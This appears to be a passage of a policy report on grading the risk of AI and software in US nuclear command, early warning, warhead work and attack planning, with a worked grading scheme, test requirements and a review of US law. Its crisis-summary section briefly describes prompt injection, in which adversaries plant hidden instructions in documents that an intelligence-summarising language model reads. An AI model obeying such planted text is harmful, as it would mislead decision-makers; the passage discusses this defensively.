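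Durkalec and colleagues sort applications by the stage of a conflict. Their grid sets five nuclear decisions against six possible effects, such as a change in leaders' ability to deliberate or in the risk of escalation. The grid would be good for planning an exercise but is less practical for approving a single program, because the assessor would have to fill in 30 boxes, mostly with guesses.

### Grading in existing government rules

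The Energy Department's nuclear safety rule, 10 CFR 830, defines a graded approach as one in which the depth of analysis, documentation and action must match seven factors: importance to safety and security, the size of the hazard, the facility's stage of life, its mission, its particular characteristics, the relative importance of radiological and other hazards, and anything else relevant.

The definition does not weight these factors, and the last one could cover almost anything. Two other parts of the rule limit the contractor's discretion. A contractor that uses a graded approach must document its reasons and submit them to the department. A low grade can reduce the amount of analysis, but the contractor may not use it to relax certain core requirements, including the technical limits within which a facility must operate.

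The department also puts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, according to whether an accident could have significant consequences beyond the site, across the site or only near the accident. Assessors start with what could happen if nothing limited the release of dangerous material. Starting with consequences makes sense for nuclear software too, because people can often agree on the worst plausible result of an error long before they can agree on its probability. But the categories themselves would not suit software, because they measure the consequences of releasing dangerous material, and a false warning releases none unless somebody acts on it.

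The Air Force's nuclear certification rules grade software by what it can control. Software that controls a critical function, such as arming, launching, releasing or targeting a weapon, faces the strictest requirements. A team independent of the developers examines it for ways it could cause or allow an event that must never happen, a process called nuclear safety cross-check analysis. Software without such control faces lighter requirements.

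This corrects the main weakness of NTI's chart, because ten lines of simple code in a launch computer can receive more scrutiny than an enormous model that orders spare parts. However, software can also lead to disaster without controlling a weapon. A missile classifier or a forecast of an enemy's reaction cannot launch anything, but either could influence someone who can. A scheme for the whole deterrent would have to consider influence over a decision as well as control over a function.

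| Scheme | What it sorts | Main factors | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbacher and Stoutland | Five groups of applications | Sophistication, cyber security and AI safety | Severity has no separate place |
| Federation of American Scientists | AI uses, in two tiers | Urgency and consequences | Little guidance on uses in between |
| Saltini | AI uses | Model, location, human control and redundancy | No rule for combining the factors |
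| McDonnell and colleagues | AI uses, by direction of effect | Mission failure and escalation | No priorities among uncertain uses |
| European Leadership Network | Risks | Technology, operations and strategy | The same questions for every application |
| Energy Department rule | Requirements for nuclear facilities | Hazard, importance and five others | Harm from misleading information |
| Air Force certification | Software in nuclear weapon systems | Control over critical functions | Influence on human decisions |

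Most of these schemes give too little weight to common-cause failure. Saltini's redundancy factor comes closest to covering it, but simply counting backups would miss a shared cause that could disable several of them at once.

### The trouble with risk matrices

A risk matrix is a chart with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, divided into boxes that each have a risk rating. Companies and governments use them widely. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that they can rank risks in the wrong order.

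Suppose a matrix rates faults by likelihood and harm, with two levels for each. Likelihood is high above 50 percent, and harm is high above 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. A fault that is low on both is rated "low", and a fault that is high on one is rated "medium". The numbers below are invented.

| Fault | Likelihood over ten years | Harm | Likelihood × harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted status report | 45% | 45 | 20.25 | Low |
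| Flickering display | 55% | 5 | 2.75 | Medium |

The corrupted report is the larger risk by a factor of more than seven, but the matrix sends the reviewers to the display first.

Cox found that this gets worse when the more likely problems are also the milder ones. If each fault's likelihood and harm, measured on these scales, add up to 75, then every fault the matrix rates low has a larger product of the two than every fault it rates medium. Reviewers would do better to choose at random, and Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. This matters for grading nuclear systems, where minor equipment faults are common and false warnings of a large attack are rare.

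Wide boxes can also group together applications with very different risks. If a box covers a hundredfold range of likelihood and a hundredfold range of harm, two applications inside it could differ in risk by a factor of nearly 10,000. Drawing the boundaries also takes judgement, and two assessors can rate an application near a boundary differently because one is slightly more optimistic.

Reviewers still have to choose which applications to examine. If five of 40 applications were seriously dangerous and there were only enough specialists to examine ten in depth, choosing ten at random would catch one or two of the dangerous ones on average. A crude screen that put four of the five in its top ten would be far better, even if it couldn't rank those ten. Without any screen, the specialists would probably examine the most expensive programmes or the ones with the most recent scandal.

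Cox called for caution in using matrices and a careful explanation of the judgements inside them, not for a ban. The reviewers could also avoid some of the errors by considering severity first and closely examining any application that could plausibly contribute to a mistaken launch, however unlikely the failure seems. This would sometimes waste months on a harmless program, but missing a dangerous one would be much worse. The top category still has to stay fairly small. If it included everything connected to NC3, the specialists would again have to choose among more than 150 systems with no guidance.

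The ratings should also stay as words, because numerical scores tempt people to average the two halves of the always/never requirement.

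## A graded assessment worked through on seven applications

The procedure below combines the useful parts of the published schemes. It starts from the worst consequence, as the Energy Department's hazard categories do, and takes other factors from the Air Force's certification rules, the Federation of American Scientists memo and Saltini. It is an illustration, not an official method, and someone who knew the secret details of these systems might assign different grades.

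### The procedure

1. **Define the application.** The assessor writes down what the software does, who acts on its output and what it replaces. "AI for maintenance" is too vague. "A model that tells the supply system which Minuteman motor generators to replace next month" is specific enough.
2. **Trace the worst credible effect.** The assessor supposes that the software produces its most harmful wrong output and that nobody catches it, then follows the consequences for warning, authorisation, communication and weapon safety. An effect is credible if the assessor can describe every step without relying on an unrelated coincidence. The effect sets the starting grade.
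3. **Judge five other factors.** These are the time people have to notice and correct an error, the independence of any human or technical check, how well engineers can test the software, how easily attackers can reach it, and what else it connects to.
4. **Assign the grade.** Serious weaknesses in these factors can raise the starting grade by one step. A proven independent safeguard can then lower the result by one step, and further safeguards earn nothing more.
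5. **Record the uncertainty.** The assessor lists the facts that the grade depends on and marks the ones that are guesses.
6. **Regrade after any change** to the software, its data, its users or the systems around it.

| Starting grade | Worst credible effect |
|---|---|
| Low | Costs time or money, or puts a few weapons out of action for a while |
| Medium | Puts a large part of the force, or one of the routes for sending orders, out of action |
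| High | Contributes to a mistaken or unauthorised launch or an accidental nuclear explosion, or blocks a valid order on every route |

The second step ignores existing checks so that the assessor credits them only once. That credit is limited to one step because safeguards that look separate often share a cause of failure. To earn it, a safeguard must use different data from the software, which rules out an officer who sees only the software's summary. The safeguard must also keep working when the software fails, and tests or experience must show that it catches this kind of error.

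A serious weakness cannot raise a grade that is already high, but it still counts because it cancels the credit for a safeguard. Without this rule, an application with a catastrophic worst case, almost no time for correction and one good safeguard would drop from high to medium.

Likelihood plays only a small part in the assessment, which risk analysts will find odd. It enters through the word "credible" and through the five factors, but assessors don't have to estimate a probability. As a result, two applications with equally bad worst cases can get the same grade even if one is a thousand times less likely to fail. That seems acceptable for deciding which software to have specialists examine first, but the grades would be a poor basis for deciding whether to cancel a programme.

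### Why adding up scores goes wrong

A simpler method would be to score each application from 1 to 5 on several factors and add up the scores. In an invented example, the maintenance tool is an opaque model on a commercial cloud service. The planning tool is ordinary software on a closed network, and staff mostly use it in peacetime.

| Application | Severity | Opacity | Exposure to attackers | Time pressure | Total |
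|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Attack planning | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Maintenance has a higher average risk score than the planning tool, 2.75 against 2.5. Yet its worst failure leaves some aircraft waiting for parts, while the planning tool's worst failure is a nuclear strike based on a wrong estimate. Adding the scores lets high opacity and exposure make up for low severity, even though opaque code cannot make a late spare part catastrophic.

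Multiplying the scores makes the result worse, giving maintenance 32 and planning 20. Risk is likelihood multiplied by harm, but these scores don't measure likelihood or harm. A severity of 5 might represent a million times as much harm as a severity of 2.

Counting severity twice puts planning ahead, 15 to 13. But a maintenance tool that scored 5 on each of the other three factors would overtake it again, 19 to 15. An assessor could keep increasing the weight on severity until the order looked right, but then the ranking would come from the assessor's judgement, and the arithmetic would only hide that.

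Under the procedure above, maintenance starts at low and can rise only to medium, while planning starts at high and can fall only to medium. The two could tie at medium, but maintenance could never be rated higher than planning.

### The seven grades

| Application | Worst credible effect | Start | Adjustments | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup-power switching | A design flaw present at every silo leaves many missiles without power | Medium | Down: separate batteries | Low |
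| Predictive maintenance, with normal inspections continuing | Missing parts keep some aircraft or missiles out of action | Low | None | Low |
| AI models of warhead ageing | A hidden defect makes one type of warhead unreliable | Medium | Up: the defect can stay hidden for years. Down: technicians test parts from real warheads | Medium |
| Cyber defence that can disconnect equipment by itself | It cuts off a relay station in a crisis and blocks a valid order on that route | Medium | Up: it acts within seconds on unfamiliar wartime traffic | High |
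| Attack planning | The president orders a strike because the estimates behind an option are wrong | High | None: no proven independent check | High |
| Early-warning classification | Commanders receive a false report of an attack | High | Up: minutes to correct it and no real attack to test it on. Down: radar | High |
| Language model summarising intelligence in a crisis | An invented or missing fact leads the president to order a strike | High | Up: no time to read the originals, and adversaries can plant text | High |

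These seven applications deliberately include most of the hard cases, which is why four of them are graded high. Four out of seven would be far too many for a complete list, which would also contain cockpit displays, navigation sensors and many other applications that should start at low. The procedure cannot rank the four high applications against one another because their risks depend on different unknowns.

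Backup power starts at medium because every silo and launch centre gets the same design, and a war could cut mains power to all of them. The batteries lower the grade because they are separate from the switch and worked in the outage before the 2008 silo fire. How long they would last is uncertain, and the assessment should record this. If technicians could not reach hundreds of silos before the batteries ran out, the grade should return to medium.

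### Predictive maintenance

Maintenance crews traditionally replace a part on a fixed schedule or after it breaks. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and repair records to estimate which parts will fail soon, so that crews can replace those first. Dumbacher and Stoutland report that the Navy's F/A-18 project shortened repairs and reduced the number of parts ordered per repair by 40 percent. Another Navy project built a digital twin of ship power plants, a computer model that tracks the condition of the real equipment. Their closest nuclear example is the air-launched cruise missile, which the Air Force planned to analyze to find components likely to make it less reliable. They do not say whether that analysis would use machine learning.

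The F/A-18 results may not carry over to missiles. Fighters fly and break often, so they produce a large repair record, whereas a Minuteman III spends nearly all its time in a silo and some of its parts may never have failed. A model can easily rate such a part as healthy because it has no data on the part failing. The problem gets worse if the missile's guidance system has to last until 2050, since no records exist of these parts at that age.

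Better monitoring could still prevent accidents. A model that monitored the battery voltage might have detected the faulty charger that caused the 2008 silo fire, but a cheap alarm with a fixed limit might have too.

The low grade depends on inspections continuing as before. A wrong forecast then leads to a shortage of parts, and mechanics discover the error when they inspect the equipment or check the stock of spares. If the Air Force skipped inspections of parts that the model rated healthy, one wrong forecast could leave the same worn part in hundreds of missiles. The starting grade would then be medium, even if the software had not changed.

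The grade also depends on how the tool collects data. A model that reads data from launch equipment through a permanent connection may give an attacker a direct route into a weapon, which is a reason to raise the grade. A model that works from typed repair records provides no such route.

### AI in warhead work

Since a ban on underground nuclear tests in 1992, the weapons laboratories have had to assess warheads without exploding them. They use simulations, laboratory experiments and surveillance (examining weapons and parts from the stockpile). *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben et al., 2023) proposes adding machine learning to every stage of a warhead's life. Digital twins of whole weapons, adjusted to match surveillance data, would forecast how the weapons age. Other models would screen new parts for defects.

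Speed is a large part of the attraction. Ahrens and colleagues say a learned model can imitate a physics simulation while running up to 1,000 times faster, with only a limited loss of accuracy. Designers could then explore far more options.

The main difficulty is a shortage of data. Training a complex model may take tens of thousands to millions of examples, but there have been few full-scale experiments and a limited number of underground tests. The laboratories therefore have to fill the gaps with simulated data, and a model trained on a simulation will learn the simulation's mistakes. One remedy is to build known physical laws into the model. Since 2019, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has run a group of projects on this approach, on learning from sparse data, and on models that people can explain. Until such problems are solved, Ahrens and colleagues would restrict AI in high-consequence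 decisions to validated solutions or to work that keeps a person involved.

A Sandia project on corrosion shows both the promise and the difficulty. In *Rapid Predictions of Part Lifetimes in Corrosive Environments*, Noell, Stavilia and colleagues studied the joints between gold and aluminium in commercial electronics. Corrosion usually appears as isolated, rare failures, so engineers tend to discover it one case at a time. The team's machine-learning model searched for vulnerable spots about 100,000 times faster than a standard simulation.

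However, the team's physics simulation showed that corrosion could destroy 95 percent of a joint before its electrical resistance changed much, so a simple resistance test could pass a joint that was almost completely corroded. The experiments meant to check the predictions also had problems. One set gave inconclusive results on the effects of temperature and humidity because the salt had not spread evenly over the samples.

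Language models arrived in weapons work in 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that August that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that all three weapons laboratories share. Venado's planned uses include studying how plutonium ages. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that the model can use some of the most sensitive US data from nuclear weapons science. This makes the leak that the Federation of American Scientists memo warns about more serious. Isolation from outside networks helps, but an insider could still ask the model for material that was previously scattered across many files.

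The Washington Times (2025) reported that NNSA was using AI in modernising warheads. According to the newspaper's summary, David Beck, then the nominee to run the agency's weapons programmes, told senators in written answers that this work covered every current warhead in the stockpile. This is of little use to an assessor, because "using AI" could mean anything from searching old documents to choosing the shape of a component.

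Some of the projects are modest. Sandia Lab News' *Early-career engineers leading an AI project for nuclear deterrence* (2026) describes a planned assistant that will correct mistakes in the digital descriptions of parts, such as missing parameters. Another tool will flag sensitive information in those files before they go to outside suppliers. Reviewers will still do the normal classification review, so they can catch what the tool misses. But the tool is also meant to speed up that review as suppliers receive more data, and hurried reviewers may start checking only what it flags.

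Other projects use AI to design hardware. NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had used AI and 3D printing to develop Aires Tide, a test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on its way to a target. The agency says this approach was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing. In May, its scientists dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet in two successful tests.

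Two successes show that the design can work, which was the purpose of the demonstration, but they are almost no evidence that it is reliable. A design that failed more than three-quarters of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing both tests. The tests also don't show how the printed parts will age. The capacitors in the B61-12 passed their flight tests too, but there were later concerns about how long they would last.

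Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, says in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the same network of AI and supercomputers will also improve warhead designs and speed up production. He distinguishes designing and building warheads, where he thinks AI can do good, from decisions to use them, which belong to the president. The distinction is sound, and it is the main reason warhead modelling gets a lower grade here than early warning. But design work is still not low-risk, because an error in a design goes into every copy of the weapon.

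The shift from studying old warheads to designing new ones also calls for a new grade. Williams (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in April that NNSA will no longer be solely a scientific stewardship organisation but one focused on weapons production. Scientists who used a model to understand an existing part could end up using it to choose the material for a new one. If the laboratories then used the same model to predict how the new part would age, the same mistake could affect both the choice and the prediction. Ahrens and colleagues also hope that AI will let designers reduce some safety margins before experimental data are available, which would leave less room for the model to be wrong.

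The grade covers the consequences of the software failing, but not of it working as intended. Williams argues that the ability to produce tailored nuclear weapons quickly would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with new weapons of their own. Rivals might instead try to match that ability. Better testing of the software would not settle this disagreement, because it is about policy.

### Planning, warning and crisis summaries

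Attack planning gets a high risk grade because of the decision it informs, even if the programs are fairly ordinary. The president's approval is not an independent check if the president sees only the finished options. A second team that calculated the options from its own data, and had a record of catching errors in exercises, could lower the grade to medium.

Radar already gives early warning a strong independent check, which would lower the grade if crews had more time and could test the classifier on real attacks. A model that only ranks bright spots for an analyst might deserve a medium grade, but one that merges satellite and radar data should stay at high.

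The crisis summariser is a hypothetical application. Overnight, 200 intelligence reports arrive, an adviser has ten minutes to brief the president, and a language model reduces the reports to one page. The best-known danger is that the model will invent a fact. The adviser can partly guard against this by looking up the source of each sentence.

Omission is harder to catch. A summary might include the fact that a missile brigade left its base but leave out the source report's explanation that it left for a scheduled exercise. Every sentence in the summary would be true and have a genuine source, so the adviser could check them all and still give the president a misleading picture.

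Attackers can also reach this tool without breaking into the network. The Federation of American Scientists memo mentions prompt injection, in which text given to a model contains hidden instructions that change what the model does. A tool that summarises intelligence has to read documents and messages written by adversaries, who could plant such instructions in them.

Bianco and Paul suggest having several AI systems check one another's sources and reasoning. This could catch random mistakes, but it should not count as an independent safeguard without evidence, because models trained on similar text may miss the same things and follow the same planted instruction. A small group of analysts who read the original reports and finish their own brief before seeing the AI version would be a better check.

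The language model at Los Alamos might summarise technical papers for a physicist who has weeks to check them. Although this is much the same task as summarising information for a crisis briefing, the model would have a much lower risk grade at Los Alamos.

### Two disputed grades

The medium grade for models of warhead ageing could reasonably be higher or lower. It depends heavily on surveillance, which can easily miss a rare defect. In an invented example, 2 percent of a large group of warheads have a corroded part, and technicians take apart ten randomly chosen warheads each year. The chance that they find at least one corroded part is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, in the first year and about 64 percent over five years.

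| Warheads examined over five years | Share with the defect among those chosen | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50, at random | 2% | 64% |
| 25, at random | 2% | 40% |
| 10, chosen by a good model | 10% | 65% |

The last row is the best argument for using AI. If a model can point technicians to the warheads most likely to have corroded, inspecting ten of those is as informative as inspecting 50 chosen at random. The most worrying use is in the second row. If managers halve the inspections because the model predicts that the warheads are healthy, they weaken the check that would show the model to be wrong. That check should then no longer count as a safeguard, and the grade would rise to high.

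To test whether the model predicts reliably, the laboratories could record its predictions about the condition of old parts before technicians open the weapons and examine them. They would also need to keep choosing some warheads at random, because inspections guided only by the model could miss defects it fails to predict.

Detecting damage earlier could lower the grade. Noell and colleagues planned to try electrochemical impedance spectroscopy, which measures how a joint responds to alternating current and might reveal corrosion sooner, but their first attempt failed because of problems with the facility. If the method worked on real parts, defects would not stay hidden as long, so there would be less reason to raise the grade, and surveillance could then bring it down to low. A model that assesses the parts that prevent an accidental explosion is a different application and should start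 at high.

The high grade for cyber defence depends on how much the tool may do without approval. If it only alerts people, staff can telephone a relay station before disconnecting it, and the grade should stay at medium. Supporters of automatic action would reply that an intruder might do serious damage during that call, so a lower grade does not prove that the slower tool is better for the deterrent as a whole.

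Tests could support a lower grade for the automatic version as well. The Navy could replay traffic from large exercises, including some where operators lost their main links and moved to backup routes, and count how often the tool disconnected a legitimate station. By the 3/n rule, about 300 simulated crises without such an error would show with 95 percent confidence that the error occurs in fewer than 1 in 100 of them. The simulations would have to resemble a real crisis, which is hard to guarantee.

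A more convincing safeguard would be a separate device with a fixed rule that stops the tool from disconnecting any station that carries nuclear orders. Engineers could test that rule thoroughly, and it would work regardless of the model's assessment of the traffic. If the rule passed those tests, the grade would fall to medium. However, an intruder who reached one of those stations would stay connected until a person acted.

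The number of routes that use the tool matters even more. If the military installed the same model on all of them, the application's rating would start at high. The fixed rule would not bring it down to medium, because the tool's speed and the unfamiliar traffic would cancel the credit for that rule.

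## Tests, reviews and legal limits for higher-risk applications

A risk grade is useful only if it changes what somebody has to do before the software goes into service. The Air Force's certification rules already work this way for software that controls weapons, but no public rule does the same for software used for warning, planning or advice. The table gives one possible set of requirements.

| Grade | Before use | In service | Who approves it |
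|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The developer's engineers review and test the software and keep a way back to the previous version | Routine security fixes, and a new grade if the use changes | The programme manager |
| Medium | The same, plus tests by an outside team, trials with tired or hurried operators, and a fallback that crews have practised | New tests after major changes, and regular work without the tool | An official outside the programme |
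| High | The same, plus confirmation from a source that does not pass through the software | New tests after every change, and a record of each disagreement with the confirming source | A senior official who has a workable alternative and can refuse |

The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends trials with operators in conditions as close to real use as possible. Testers could plant errors in a tool's output during a night shift and count how many the crew catches. If the crew caught all of 30 planted errors, the 3/n rule would give 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten. This limit is much looser than the one-in-a-million limits for warheads, but a few weeks of exercises could be enough to establish it. The main concern is that crews may be more alert when they know someone is testing them.

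A fallback needs testing too, because it can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. The Army corps that used Maven, for example, needed far fewer people for targeting. If a command reassigns the people a tool has replaced, they won't be there to take over when the tool is switched off. The simplest test is to switch the tool off without warning during an exercise and time the work. If nuclear planners then need eight hours to prepare an option, the fallback is adequate in peacetime but too slow for a crisis.

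Applications at the top grade also need a rule, set in advance, for what happens when the software and the confirming source disagree. Commanders should see both answers, because combining them into one moderate-looking score would hide the disagreement that the second source is meant to reveal.

### Five areas for minimum standards

Dumbacher and Stoutland want the administration and Congress to agree on minimum thresholds for digital systems in five areas: intrusion, access, corrupted information, explainability and integration. They leave the thresholds themselves open. For a missile-warning classifier, the five areas might lead to these tests:

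| Area | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Can an attacker change the model or its output? | An outside team tries for several months, with the source code and an insider's password |
| Access | Do crews still receive warnings when links are jammed or overloaded? | Staff cut the links one at a time during an exercise |
| Corrupted information | Can false data produce a convincing attack? | Testers feed altered sensor records and training data to a copy of the system |
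| Explainability | Can an officer find out in time why the software reported a missile? | Testers time officers as they check true and false reports |
| Integration | Does the software upset the systems around it? | Crews run it beside the old system for months and compare the results |

Engineers can set some of these thresholds as numbers, for example by requiring officers to reject nine out of ten false reports within three minutes. A numerical limit would be hard to justify for intrusion, so a sensible threshold would specify the attack that the system has to withstand, including how much time the testers get and what they know at the start.

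Explainability is the easiest area in which to meet a requirement without improving officers' decisions. A developer can add a screen that highlights the part of an image that supposedly led to the result, but this may make officers trust a wrong report more. An explanation should count towards the requirement only if officers who see it reject more false reports than officers who don't, without also rejecting more true ones.

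Dumbacher and Stoutland recommend security and reliability measures at every milestone in a programme, independent tests before the system becomes operational, and further tests while it is in use. They cite JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, which urged the Pentagon to test AI beyond its expected conditions to find unexpected weaknesses. They say the government must seriously consider an alternative if a system still cannot meet the requirements.

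### Organisations and fail-safe reviews

Even a thorough test of a model does not cover the organisation that will use it. In November 2026, Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that AI's military consequences depend on the organisations that use it, not on the capabilities of any individual model. Armed forces usually gain more from fitting a technology into their training, doctrine and routines than from inventing it.

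Testing a program on its own can miss dangers that depend on how it is used. Suppose two headquarters buy the same program for summarising intelligence. One keeps analysts who read the original reports, while the other cuts them to save money. A test of the program would give both headquarters the same result, although only the first has kept an independent check. The choice of model still matters. In Payne's simulated crises, models responded very differently to deadlines, so replacing one with another could change the advice even if the staff and procedures stayed the same.

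Fail-safe reviews are independent, periodic reviews of nuclear and related systems as a whole, meant to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one from 1990 to 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. One result was that Trident submarine crews now need a code from outside the submarine to launch. This strengthened the "never" half of the always/never requirement but somewhat weakened the "always" half, because the code has to reach the submarine.

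Congress ordered another review in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. The Pentagon said later that year that it had commissioned an independent study of its nuclear weapons, NC3 and warning systems. No detailed findings seem to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the reviewers looked at machine learning or whether the Pentagon acted on their advice. Much of this secrecy is justified because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. But the Pentagon could publish the review's scope, the number of recommendations and how many it has carried out without describing any weaknesses.

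In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct a new generation of reviews that cover AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test a technology. She argues that AI may undermine all three assumptions. She also points out that the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

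The case for such reviews is strong, particularly because AI used in intelligence or conventional targeting can influence a nuclear decision without belonging to a nuclear program. An office that approves one program at a time would miss that influence. A review could start by listing every AI tool whose output reaches nuclear commanders, directly or through other systems, and then switch some of them off in an exercise.

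A review every few years will not keep up with software that changes every few weeks, so it should also check whether the Pentagon's own procedures reliably catch changes that require a new grade. Because reviewers normally recommend changes rather than make them, their influence depends on whether someone has to respond to their recommendations.

### US law and policy on human control

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress passes every year, has contained a policy on AI and nuclear weapons since fiscal year 2025. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It mentions how weapons systems function, how crews validate communications from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use.

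This is a statement of policy. It requires no tests, sets no penalty and makes no official responsible for enforcing it. It protects human action after the president decides, but not the quality of the information behind the decision, so a strike ordered after a misleading briefing could still comply.

The Biden administration introduced a more direct ban in October 2024, when it issued National Security Memorandum 25 and an accompanying framework. The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. It was broader than section 1638 because it covered "informing" those decisions. In June 2026 President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) rescinded and replaced the Biden memorandum, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on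 AI* (2026). That removed the basis for the framework's ban, which may no longer apply. A presidential memorandum cannot repeal section 1638, which is part of a statute.

NSPM-11 also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or modify an AI system that US forces depend on without prior approval. This requirement should make a commercial model less likely to change between testing and use, but slow approval could delay an urgent repair.

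The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before the military uses it (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. Since the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and explain the reason.

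The directive governs weapons, not tools such as missile classifiers or planning software, so it is a poor fit for most of the applications that deserve a high grade. It may also have changed, because NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon a 90-day deadline to update it, running from 5 June to 3 September 2026.

HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reports that NSPM-12, a memorandum issued a week after NSPM-11, replaced directives from 1990 and 2022 on the cyber security of national security systems. Programmes need to revise any security plan that still relies on the older directives.

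The fiscal 2026 act comes closest to a graded approach for military AI in general. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the act requires a security policy for all the Pentagon's AI that covers dangers such as poisoned data and counterfeit parts. It also requires a team to develop a common way of assessing models. Basumallik and colleagues add that the team must set levels of assessment based on the risk of the final use.

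But the team has until June 2027 to finish its framework, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. That threshold makes sense for office software but could exclude a tool that only a few dozen nuclear planners or presidential advisers use. For nuclear applications, the Pentagon should choose which tools to assess based on their worst credible effect, regardless of how many people use them.

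The Pentagon's leadership has also been pressing for speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true of a tool for filling in travel forms, but the claim would need evidence for early warning, because a delay usually leaves an older system in service, whereas a bad tool could mislead the president.

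### The proposed ban and the agreement with China

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 would set a firmer rule by categorically prohibiting the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). For autonomous weapons and military AI more generally, the draft would also require ways for people to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how systems select targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

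The ban would rule out a "dead hand" that launches nuclear weapons automatically, but it would not stop AI from giving bad advice to the people who make decisions. It also would not prohibit using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, although a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The database might help more with the applications in between, since their risks are so hard to estimate partly because there are few records of near misses.

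The House Armed Services Committee draft instead gave the Pentagon a year to update its own policy, in a section that directly follows one on deploying AI models rapidly. The compromise version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill on 8 December 2026, so the Senate committee's ban had no legal force.

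The United States also has an understanding with China. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first joint statement on the matter by their leaders, and neither government seems to have withdrawn it since. But it is a political statement that does not define human control and provides no way to check compliance. Perry World House notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that decides to launch, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

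Inspecting each other's launch software would be nearly impossible for two countries, since neither would hand over its code and either could change it after an inspection. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that international agreements have to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. For example, the United States and China could tell each other which launch steps always require a person, and give notice before exercises that might look like a change in those steps.

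Perry World House disputes the common objection that AI changes too fast for such agreements. It argues that an agreement can stay relevant for years because armed forces can only absorb AI slowly. This argument is more convincing for launch procedures, which take years of training to change, than for a planning tool that receives continuous updates.

### Who can stop a programme

Many officials can delay a nuclear programme, but it is much less clear who can reject one. Individual managers run the delivery-system programmes and report to an under secretary of defense. NNSA manages the warheads. Strategic Command coordinates the modernisation of NC3, but the Air Force, the Navy and several civilian officials are responsible for buying and maintaining its parts. The Nuclear Weapons Council, a group of senior officials from the Departments of Defense and Energy, endorses military requirements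 and approves trade-offs between the two departments.

Dumbacher and Stoutland cite the Defense Innovation Board, which found that officials with overlapping roles could slow or obstruct software programmes but not cancel them. When reviewers can delay a programme but have no clear power to refuse it, the programme loses time and can still enter service with the flaws they found. Some of the specialists Dumbacher and Stoutland interviewed also thought that the defense secretary's office and the council were giving less strategic guidance than under previous administrations.

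The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes adding two bodies to the council: the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. They could join as full members or attend a subcommittee. Adding them to a subcommittee looks fairly easy, since the law does not fix the council's subcommittees. The memo also proposes that the digital office and Strategic Command apply a standard risk assessment to AI in nuclear systems.

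The proposal would help because the council needs people who can recognise a weak test of a machine-learning system. But both bodies also develop or promote AI, so they have a reason to want it adopted. Adding expertise also doesn't give the council authority. It would be worth adding a rule that no high-grade application enters service until an independent tester has reported to the council and the council has answered each serious objection in writing.

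The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, is the natural candidate for that role. The Senate committee's draft would make the office responsible for checking autonomous systems against adversaries who adapt. But the administration's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The fiscal 2026 act already requires the defense secretary to provide a certification to Congress before eliminating certain teams that attack systems during operational tests.

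Congress has the strongest power to stop a programme, because it can withhold money. The fiscal 2026 act limits funds for Combined JADC2 until the Pentagon provides a framework for guiding investments and measuring progress. Congress also commonly imposes smaller penalties. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would withhold 15 percent of the Air Force secretary's travel budget until Congress receives a strategy for maintaining Minuteman III, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026).

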